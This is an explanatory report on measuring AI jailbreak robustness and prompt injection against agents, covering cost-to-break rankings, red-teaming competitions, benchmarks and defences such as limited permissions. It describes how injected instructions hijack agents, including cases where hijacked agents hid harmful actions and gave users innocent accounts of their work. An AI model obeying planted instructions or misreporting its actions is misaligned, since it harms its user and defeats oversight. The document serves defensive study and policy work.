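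Developers have legal worries of their own. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could later help someone prove negligence, which gives a company a reason not to acknowledge a report. (The sender will usually have kept a copy.)

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose four immediate changes:

- Non-disclosure agreements should protect harmful outputs and complete prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. They should also allow reports to governments and other affected developers.
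- Developers should publish their severity rubrics in enough detail for an expert to apply them.
- Reporting routes should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
- Companies should regularly share data on jailbreaks and repairs. An industry body called the Frontier Model Forum has already arranged an agreement for this among its members, but the public can't see how much they use it.

The longer-term proposal is for an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them on one rubric, and warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have a limited period to make repairs before the researcher could publish, and they would jointly pay for rewards. The clearinghouse would be modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American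 universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into that centre's existing process, though developers can still choose whether to respond.

Both men would benefit professionally from better channels, and much of their evidence comes from their own dealings with developers, but the terms of the bounty programmes are easy to check. A clearinghouse would also publish data that regulators currently lack on how often people jailbroke each model, how severely, and how long the repair took. Outsiders could use those records to check Anthropic's forecast of how often public jailbreaks would be available.

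### From one company's draft to an industry proposal

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), it grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of the four CJS axes. The idea now has support from a body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, rather than only from a single developer and its partners. The rating is still a proposal, however, and it would still grade the failures of the companies behind it.

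Resilient Cyber would prefer an organisation with broader membership to own the scale, such as the security non-profit OWASP. OWASP is already developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers data poisoning and misbehaving agents as well as jailbreaks and had reached version 0.8 by the summer. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and so has a stake in the recommendation, but the founding members also include people from NIST, the NSA and several of the developers.

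The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to set up their own safety standards body without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027. If that body, OWASP and the US government each used a different severity scale, the next dispute could begin with which scale to use.

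## Comparing models by what it costs to break them

A severity scale rates individual jailbreaks, but a buyer choosing between chatbots, or a regulator with a limited testing budget, needs to compare whole products. In July 2026 FAR.AI, the non-profit that Adam Gleave runs, published a ranking of four leading models by how much an attacker must spend to break them. Breaking two of them cost less than $300, and FAR.AI found no attack that worked reliably on the other two.

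### Four models and 1,500 attacks

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They started with 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These techniques can be combined into more than 100 million attacks, so the team tried 1,000 combinations chosen at random and 500 put together by one experienced red-teamer.

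Every model received the same attacks through its developer's API, with the developer's filters in place. But Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a lower reasoning setting than the others in the first stage, which probably made them slightly easier to break.

The team wrote 360 forbidden requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They first tested each combination on eight requests per field. If it worked on at least half, they tested it on 24 new requests, and if it again worked on at least half, they tested it on all 72. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one field.

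| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had none. Grok did not clearly improve between versions. The expert's list contained ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four fields Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

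An automated judge decided which answers counted as successful attacks. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand and found that the judge had counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%, so the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than reported.

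The judge missed a third of the successes in biology. At that rate, even a jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 67% on average. This weakens one of the more reassuring results, that none of the four models had a universal jailbreak in biology. The misses can't have been spread evenly, though, since ten combinations passed on Grok 4.3.

### What the price includes

The headline prices are simple averages: the API fees for testing a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also calculate what a thrifty attacker would pay, who checks each combination quickly and confirms only the promising ones:

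$$C=\bar c\,\big[K_1+\bar s\,(K_2-K_1)\big]\times\frac{n}{W}\times r$$

- $\bar c$ is the average price of one request.
- $K_1$ is the number of requests in the quick check (8), and $K_2$ is the number needed to confirm that a jailbreak is reliable (103).
- $\bar s$ is the share of combinations that pass the quick check.
- $n$ is the number of combinations in the pool, and $W$ is the number expected to pass both checks.
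- $r$ is a correction, never below 1, for jailbreaks that are near-copies of each other.

In an invented example, a request costs 5 cents, 10% of combinations pass the quick check, and 50 out of 1,000 pass both checks. Each combination then takes 17.5 requests on average, or about 88 cents. The attacker has to try about 20 combinations, for a total of $17.50. If $r$ is 1.5 because many of the 50 are alike, the total rises to about $26.

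By this method, breaking Grok 4.5 cost between $102 and $206 in the four fields where it broke, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost between $307 and $581. The order of the models stays the same, but "under $300" no longer holds for Gemini. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in cyber as $24, while the second method gives $206. The statement also says that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every field, although the technical report records no universal jailbreak in biology.

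Neither price includes wages, the cost of building FAR.AI's tools or the cost of replacing banned accounts. AISI's expert hours measure the labour that these prices leave out. A price measured in API fees also depends on what the developer charges. If SpaceXAI halved its API fees, breaking Grok would cost half as much, even with the same safeguards.

The prices probably overstate how hard it would be for a skilled attacker to break the two weaker models. More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, so an attacker with a list of those combinations would usually need only one or two tries.

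### What "held" means

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound, not a budget that FAR.AI spent without success. By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share that work is probably below 3 in 1,000, so an attacker would need to try at least 333 on average. Timm and colleagues estimate that this search would cost at least $14,200.

The reported figure is the same $14,200 for every pairing of model and field in which testers found no successful attack, including biology on Grok 4.5, so it can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing twice as many combinations without success would have roughly doubled the figure without the models being any safer.

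The bound also applies only to attacks drawn at random from the same 67 techniques. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them on thousands of combinations would have cost too much. AISI's experts, who adapted their attacks and had extra access, broke GPT-5.6 in every round of testing. Both results can be correct because "held" means that none of 1,500 fixed attacks worked reliably. That is good evidence that a model would resist an attacker who copies techniques from a forum, but weak evidence that it would resist an expert who keeps trying.

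### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the ranking. Its central requirement is that no known or easily discovered version of the 67 techniques, alone or combined, can reliably get a model to give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails lacks protection its competitors already have, but one that passes is not necessarily secure.

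The standard leaves developers to choose their own defences, but Timm and colleagues make five recommendations, based on published methods and their own red-teaming:

| Recommendation | Purpose | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the model's written reasoning | Catch harmful help even when the final answer disguises it | Published research by OpenAI |
| Monitor its internal activity | Catch harmful answers that a text filter would miss | The probe in Anthropic's newer classifiers |
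| Filter inputs and outputs separately | Stop known attacks and plainly dangerous answers | Layered safeguards at Anthropic since May 2025 and OpenAI since July 2025 |
| Train the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's | Keep users from switching off safety rules | Published training methods from OpenAI |
| Test combinations of jailbreaks | Find attacks that work only together | FAR.AI's red-teaming |

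FAR.AI suggests that governments make the standard a condition of public purchasing and use it to decide which models need closer testing. A purchasing department could require the seller to name the exact version on offer, let an outside laboratory draw a fresh sample of combinations, and repeat the test after each major update. Without a fresh sample, a developer could train its filters on the 1,500 combinations already used.

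The department would have to add a limit on false positives, because the standard has none. It would also need tests for its own risks. A hospital, for example, probably cares more about leaked patient records than about whether a stranger can get a recipe for nerve gas. Public purchasing would mostly protect people other than the buyer, by giving developers a commercial reason to make their models harder to break.

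### Subtracting one score from another

*Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduces a trial version, 0.5, of a jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The benchmark measures the share of a model's answers to harmful prompts that are safe, first without jailbreaks and then with them. The difference is the model's "Resilience Gap". If 80% of answers are safe normally and 60% under attack, the gap is 20 percentage points. The average gap was 19.8 points across 39 text models and 25.3 points across five that also read images.

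The gap between a model's ordinary safety score and its score under attack shows how much the ordinary score overstates safety. But the gap is a poor way to choose between two models. Suppose one model's score falls from 99% to 84% under attack and another's falls from 60% to 55%. The second model has the smaller gap, 5 points against 15, but gives nearly three times as many unsafe answers under attack, so a buyer needs the score under attack as well as the gap.

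Errors by the judge also shrink the gap. MLCommons reports that its judge passed 17.1% of unsafe answers as safe and marked 29.7% of safe answers as unsafe. At those error rates, if the true share of safe answers fell from 80% to 60%, the measured share would fall from about 60% to 49%, or 11 points instead of 20. MLCommons warns against relying on this version of the benchmark for high-stakes decisions. It also kept the models anonymous, so a buyer could not have used the results. A company can still run the benchmark on its own system and keep the records as evidence for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI.

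### Counting only real harm

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, show that an automated judge can badly distort a comparison. They had five copies of a very small model generate 225 attacks each on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, two older models. The attacks were attempts to get explosives instructions, a phishing email and help breaking into a computer. One researcher then read every answer that the judge had scored as a success and counted only those with specific, usable steps.

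| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Success according to the automated judge | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| Usable harmful content, checked by a person | 45.8% | 0% |

Each company's model judged the other's answers, and GPT-4o often scored Claude's neatly organised refusals as successful attacks. Claude gave no usable help, but a buyer who relied on the judge's scores would have thought Claude was about two thirds as easy to break as GPT-4o.

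The exact percentages depend on the judgment of one person, who read each answer once and did not record the individual decisions. But GPT-4o also did much worse than Claude when three automated graders applied a stricter published rubric. The two that scored every answer put GPT-4o at 43% and 44%, and Claude at 12% and 5%. The finding that GPT-4o did worse is therefore more certain than Claude's score of zero. Riegler and colleagues want buyers to base purchasing decisions on harm measured this way, for the whole system they will use.

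### Newer rankings and the people behind them

Rankings go out of date quickly. In August, F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) also ranked Fable 5 highest and Grok 4.5 lowest for security, which supports FAR.AI's result. In a later ranking, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, the newer Grok 4.7 was third. F5's and FAR.AI's tests differ, but Grok's rise fits FAR.AI's claim that developers can fix these weaknesses with known methods.

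Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers the models of late 2026, reports that a single jailbreak attempt had a 2.9% chance of getting help with a biological weapon from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance from Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 24 tries on Astra and 11 on Neon for an even chance of at least one success. One success is much less than a universal jailbreak, so these figures can't be used to update FAR.AI's prices.

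Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents an index that also counts wrongful refusals. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests it answers, and gives more weight to the first share.

Many of the testers have something to gain. F5 sells security products, so it benefits when customers worry about attacks. Artificial Analysis worked with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which make models themselves, to draw up the list of risks behind its index. FAR.AI tests models for developers before release, and reporting that a model costs very little to break attracts attention to its work. None of this makes the results wrong, and FAR.AI offers governments and established researchers an unredacted report so they can check its claims.

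### Models that anyone can download

FAR.AI's ranking covers only closed models. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports a separate test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model refused every direct harmful request, but three simple jailbreaks succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every field. One took about 45 minutes to develop and another 150. The third took 15 minutes because somebody had already published it for the previous DeepSeek model and it still worked unchanged. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

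*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reports the same pattern in a newer Chinese model from Moonshot. The model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, and with up to 99.4% once the researchers added one short, fixed piece of text.

The DeepSeek attacks went through the company's own paid service, so they did not require access to the weights. DeepSeek could add filters to that service, but not to downloaded copies, whose owners can also retrain the model. Refusals are learned behavior stored in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned, so further training can overwrite them. Closed models are also exposed if the developer lets customers retrain them. *Illusory Safety* (2025) describes attacks of this kind on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as DeepSeek. However, a company that offers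 retraining can screen the customer's training data or close the service.

The meaning of an open-weight model's robustness score therefore depends on the attacker. A shop that runs the model as a customer service assistant can use the score, because its customers can type messages but cannot change the parameters. A government worried about biological weapons should assume that a serious attacker will remove the safeguards, and give a high score little weight. Artificial Analysis makes a similar assumption when it tests open-weight models on its own computers without safety classifiers, but tests closed models through their developers' services. The comparison is fair for judging what a misuser can get, but not for judging the shop's risk, because the shop can add its own filters.

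### CAISI's comparisons with Chinese models

For that government, the more important evidence is what the model can do. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, compared the model's ability and cost with those of American models but did not test jailbreaks. Using nine benchmarks, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the best American ones, whereas DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. The model solved 32% of difficult hacking puzzles, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%.

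CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to win, so its choice of tests could be biased. It chose the benchmarks before it saw the results, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. Two of the benchmarks were not public, which made it harder for developers to train on the answers.

CAISI and AISI then published a joint report on Moonshot's Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). One of its tests gives a model a known software flaw and measures whether the model can build a complete attack from it. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

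According to a Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. The assessment would cover jailbreaks and the hijacking of AI agents. A basic jailbreak test would fit easily into that time, since the quickest attack on DeepSeek took 15 minutes, but a good measurement of capability might not.

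In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that compares Chinese open-weight models with equipment from Huawei, which American networks bought because it was cheap and later had to remove. Its recommendations include building an American alternative and finding out where Chinese models are running. It warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave. That may be a good reason for caution about Chinese models, but a purchasing rule based only on country of origin would have allowed Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, American models that cost little to break.

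### Does the weakest model set the risk?

FAR.AI argues that an attacker whom one model refuses will try others, so safety across the market depends largely on the weakest of the leading models. This is plausible when the models are about equally capable. When they are not, the attacker wants the most capable model they can afford to break:

$$\text{help available to the attacker}=\max_{i:\;c_i\le B}u_i$$

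Here $u_i$ is the uplift from model $i$ once broken, $c_i$ is the cost of breaking it, and $B$ is the attacker's budget. Take three invented models and an attacker with $1,000:

| Model | Cost to break | Rise in the attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| P | $20,000 | 10 points |
| Q | $300 | 6 points |
| R | $60 | 5 points |

The attacker breaks Q and gains 6 points. Without P's safeguards the attacker would gain 10, so they are worth having even though Q and R are weak. Repairing R, the weakest, changes nothing while the attacker can still break Q. Repairing Q alone reduces the gain by one point. Only repairing both reduces it to zero, which is the best argument for a minimum standard that covers every developer.

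If R is an open-weight model, nobody can repair it, and an attacker can always get at least 5 points. The safeguards on P and Q then protect only the difference between those models and R. Judging by Kimi K3's score, that difference looked large for hacking in July, but it may not have stayed large. The Next Web reported in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% on a hacking test, against 33% for its predecessor, and Moonshot released the new model's weights in November. American developers had also released stronger models by then, so safeguards on the best closed models could still be keeping some abilities out of reach.

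Tools can narrow the difference further. Riegler and colleagues built a system around a very small model, and the system found all nine flaws they had planted in a program. Without the system's hand-built parts, the same model found none that a crash test could confirm. An attacker with good tools may therefore need a less capable model than a test of the model alone would suggest.

Strong safeguards on closed models also expose attackers to detection and bans. Attackers can avoid both by running a downloaded model, so the developer of an open-weight model has to reduce the danger before release. Moonshot says it removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which lowered the model's score on the hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

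## Prompt injection against AI agents in use

FAR.AI's prices measure what it costs a user to get forbidden help from a chatbot. They are a poor guide to the safety of an AI agent, a model connected to tools so it can act for its user, for example by sorting email or paying bills. The main danger with agents is prompt injection, in which hidden instructions make the agent act against its user. The attacker may be a stranger with no account on the product, and the harm comes from an action the agent takes with the user's permissions.

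Several defences against jailbreaks work badly against prompt injection. Banning accounts doesn't stop an attacker who doesn't have one. Filters for dangerous content don't help much, because an action like forwarding an email is ordinary and is a failure only if the user didn't want it. Attempts also take little effort. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and hijack every agent that follows its instructions.

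### The missing deadline

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One message looks like marketing but contains an instruction to mark another email, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. If the agent follows the instruction, the summary looks complete and the user misses the deadline.

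A user may never find out that a prompt injection worked on their agent, whereas someone who jailbreaks a chatbot knows that the attack worked. The user could see what happened in the agent's log, but few people read long logs of routine work.

### 1.8 million attempts

In March and April 2025 Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public competition to attack AI agents, sponsored by AISI and several developers. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one scenario, the agent was a medical assistant that could look up patients' records. Automated judges scored the attacks, and human experts reviewed appeals.

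The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly. Gray Swan reported the highest failure rate, 6.49% of chats, for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. It kept seven models anonymous at the developers' request, so a buyer could not look up their results.

The competition allowed both direct attacks, typed by the user, and indirect attacks, hidden in other material. Indirect attacks had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. These averages are on a different basis from the overall 3.4%, so the difference between the two types of attack is more meaningful than the size of either rate. A company that tests its agent only by typing hostile requests could therefore miss the more serious weakness.

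Gray Swan's team then tried 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attempt per scenario, the attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. Within ten attempts, they succeeded in nearly all scenarios on most models. Attacks that had worked on robust models usually worked on weaker ones too. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, which is a reason not to rely on one of them to supervise another.

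More capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and scored better on capability tests, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack.

### A second competition, with concealment

Gray Swan held a successor competition in late 2025, which Dziemian and colleagues analyse. It covered only indirect attacks, and in nearly all scenarios an attack succeeded only if the agent also hid what it had done from the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37.

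Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness, the same share AISI had found, and with 13 models even that weak relationship could be due to chance.

Dziemian and colleagues call their attack success rates an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the user's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But the rates also include participants' failed drafts, which a criminal would not send. When the team reran successful attacks on the same models, those on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. Suppose an attacker sends one email to 1,000 inboxes managed by agents, using a model on which 0.5% of attacks succeed. An average draft would hijack about five agents, while an attack that had already worked could hijack 500 if the inboxes resembled the one the attacker practised on.

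Attacks transferred mostly from more robust models to less robust ones. The 44 saved attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. One template, with small wording changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An assessor on a small budget should therefore start with attacks that broke the most robust model available.

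The competition now runs in repeated rounds. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents in the form companies deploy them. The bounty should be more useful to a regulator than the earlier rounds because it tests the whole product, whose permissions and filters can stop an attack that works on the model.

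### What the system cards report

Developers use attacks saved from these competitions to test new models. In September 2026 Anthropic published results for 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, chosen because they had worked on several models. The table gives the chance that an attacker finds one that works within the stated number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
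| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others fell between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran with their usual safety classifiers but without Anthropic's special protections against prompt injection. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, did about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test.

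These are good results against reused attacks. Developers also receive the competition's attacks on their own models, so they can train later models to resist them. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) shows how much a new attack can matter. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Red-teamers from CAISI and AISI wrote new attacks for that model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the red-teamers had not practised on.

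Progress from one system card to the next is also hard to measure. Fable 5.1's attack success rate of 0.7% after ten attempts is far below the 33.6% that Narisetty and colleagues cite for Claude Opus 4.5, but the two models faced different attacks.

How often prompt injection succeeds depends heavily on the agent's task. After 15 attempts, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 4.1% when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other tools. VentureBeat reports a wider gap for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model worked through a screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th the success rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

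CAISI also recommends reporting each harmful task separately. Its experiment included five tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average attack success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If every task had been equally easy, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded, so some tasks must have stayed difficult. A buyer needs to know which ones. An agent that always refuses the ransom task but readily runs a stranger's program is still dangerous, because that program can steal the files and demand the ransom itself.

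### Resisting the instruction or limiting the damage

One way to defend an agent is to make the model ignore planted instructions. Developers mark outside text as data, add a detector, or train the model to rank the user's instructions above anything in a document. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* explains why this is unlikely to work completely. Its author, David C, is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published the article in December 2025.

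SQL injection is an attack in which text typed into a web form becomes a command to a database. Programmers can prevent it by marking which part of a query is data, which the database then never executes. A language model has no such separation between commands and data, so a label such as "this is only data" is just more text. The security specialists Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, quoted by Willison (2025), add that attackers can copy any markers the developer uses and claim any priority the developer assigns.

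Resistance is still worth having, because an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts is easier to notice than one who needs two.

The alternative is to assume that the agent will sometimes believe the attacker, and limit what it can then do. There are three common methods:

- **Permissions:** an agent that summarises documents gets no power to send them outside the company.
- **Separation:** the part of the system that reads untrusted text cannot choose the next action. CaMeL works like this.
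- **Confirmation:** a person approves payments and other actions that are hard to undo.

David C recommends a simple rule that came out of an online discussion. While an agent processes material from someone, it should have only that person's powers. The deadline example shows why such a rule can be necessary. Forbidding the agent to contact strangers would not have helped, because marking emails as read is part of its job. Under the rule, a marketing email could not affect any other message, because its sender has no right to touch the user's inbox. But the agent could no longer read all the messages together and sort them by importance, which is what the user wanted.

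Confirmation takes time and attention, and if an agent asks for approval 60 times a day, many users will probably stop reading the requests. The request also has to come from ordinary software that shows the actual recipient and amount. The agent's own description of an action is not good enough, because the second competition produced thousands of cases in which an agent did something harmful and gave the user an innocent account of its work.

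Anthropic has tried to reduce interruptions in its programming agent, Claude Code. The default setting uses a detector to check incoming material and a classifier to block dangerous actions. Anthropic says an attack would have to defeat both independently, but testers should still attack the two together, as with any layered defence.

The two approaches give an assessor different kinds of evidence:

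| | Making the model resist | Limiting what it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Success rate for a stated attacker and number of attempts | A list of permissions, and tests that forbidden actions fail |
| When the evidence expires | When the model or the attacks change | When the permissions or tools change |
| Main cost | Training, testing and false alarms | Tasks the agent can no longer do, and time spent on approvals |
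| Remaining risk | Attacks nobody has tried | Harm through permitted actions, and faults in the software |

The second column is much easier to check. Without any clever wording, an assessor can try to make the agent's account pay an unknown recipient and see whether the software refuses. For high-stakes uses, it is reasonable to require these limits first and treat the model's resistance to prompt injection as a second line of defence.

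### Attacks on products

Researchers have shown many times that prompt injection works on products people use. In June 2025, for example, the security firm Aim Labs disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could make the assistant leak internal data by sending one email, without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft repaired the flaw and said no customers had been affected. Cases like this prove that a product was vulnerable, but not that criminals were exploiting it.

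The largest theft to involve a company's own AI tool is harder to interpret. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026) summarises the company's explanation that the hackers spent months getting into its systems through fake job interviews, a doctored developer tool and compromised internal AI tools. Cabral's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials linked to the affected engineers.

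People quickly disagreed about AI's part in the theft. Four days before Binance explained it, Sinkewicz's *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (2026) quoted a warning that the theft signalled a wave of AI hacking. The headline of Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (2026) blames employees for "vibe coding", or letting AI write software with little checking. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the exchange's own AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

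Segal's reading fits Binance's explanation best. Fake interviews and doctored software are old methods, and they could have given the hackers an engineer's access without any AI. The tool's importance depends on whether that access was enough to reach the withdrawal system. If it was, the tool may only have saved the hackers time.

The theft should not count as a proven case of prompt injection either. A "compromised" tool could have read a planted instruction, but someone could also have stolen its login or altered its code. Tight permissions would have helped in all three cases, but training the model to resist planted instructions would have helped in only the first.

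### Why incident counts and test results differ

A regulator might hope to skip the tests and count real incidents. The number of reports it can expect depends on four things:

$$\text{expected reports}=N\times a\times s\times r$$

- $N$ is the number of tasks in which agents read outside material.
- $a$ is the share of those tasks in which the material contains an attack.
- $s$ is the share of attacks that succeed.
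- $r$ is the share of successes that someone notices and reports.

A test measures only $s$. Suppose agents do 10 million such tasks a month, one in 100,000 involves an attack, 1% of attacks succeed, and users report 10% of the successes. That makes 100 attacks and one success a month, but only about one report every ten months. If an update then makes the agent five times easier to hijack, and reports arrive at random, there is still a 22% chance that none arrives in the next three months. A test with 1,000 attacks should show the change at once, with about 50 successes instead of 10.

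Incident counts can also change without any change in robustness. If a company lets its agent make payments, more criminals will target it and $a$ will rise. If the company improves its logs, $r$ will rise and its product will look worse than a rival's with poor logs. Attackers who hide their attacks lower $r$, so the most skilful attacks are the least likely to be counted.

Low numbers today are therefore not very reassuring. David C notes that SQL injection was first described in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, after many website owners had added databases without protecting them. He fears that prompt injection will follow a similar pattern as companies add language models to most of their software.

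### Monitoring an agent after release

Good monitoring would combine both kinds of evidence, and it starts with logs. David C suggests recording enough to identify suspicious activity, which may mean logging everything the model reads and writes and every tool it uses. Failed actions deserve attention because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. The log should also record the software version and the permissions in force. Detailed logs contain private data, so the company needs limits on who can read them and how long it keeps them.

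Incident reports should include attacks that came close to causing harm. Legal duties to report, such as those in the EU's AI Act, mostly begin once serious harm has occurred, by which time an email carrying the attack may have reached thousands of other users. A useful report would identify the type of material that carried the injected instruction, what the agent did, and how many other agents read the same material. It should also give the number of tasks the agents performed, since ten incidents in a thousand tasks are much worse than ten in a billion.

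Many companies buy their agents, so they depend on the seller for this information. In *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (이, 2026), a column on the Binance theft, the Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook recommends contracts that specify how soon the seller must report an incident, which records it must provide and who pays for the damage. He also points out that under Korean data protection law, a company remains responsible for personal data even if a well-known supplier provided the AI.

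An agent needs retesting whenever its model, tools or permissions change. Rerunning saved attacks takes little effort and shows whether an old weakness has returned. Skilled testers then need time to write new attacks for the updated version and report results for each harmful task and number of attempts. A new tool can justify a test even if the model is the same, because an injected instruction that could previously only corrupt a summary may now trigger a payment.

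None of this protects anyone unless the results lead to action. The company could commit to rules like these before release:

| Finding | Immediate restriction | Condition for lifting it |
|---|---|---|
| A repeatable attack sends private data to an outsider | The agent loses the power to send data outside | New attacks of that kind fail in a retest |
| An update raises the success rate for a serious task above a set limit | The company restores the previous version | The repaired update meets the limit |
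| Logging stops working | The agent can read but not act | Logs are complete again, and staff have checked the gap |

A company can switch off an agent's payments on the day it learns of an attack and leave the rest of the product running, which is a much narrower restriction than the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June. Lee also wants a "kill switch" that disconnects the agent and cancels its permissions, which would be worth rehearsing before anyone needs it.

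### Official guidance so far

Government bodies have mostly issued advice on testing and design. In its January 2025 guidance, updated that December, CAISI advises testers to keep improving shared tests, write new attacks for each system, examine harmful tasks one by one and allow repeated attempts. In 2026, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* added that comparing models can help buyers, because the leading models differed widely in the second competition. CAISI and AISI receive the full data from that competition, so they could rerun attacks the public has never seen.

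In its article, the NCSC focuses on design and links its advice to ETSI TS 104 223, a European standard on basic security for AI systems. It warns buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Neither CAISI nor the NCSC sets a maximum success rate for attacks, and their articles do not bind companies.

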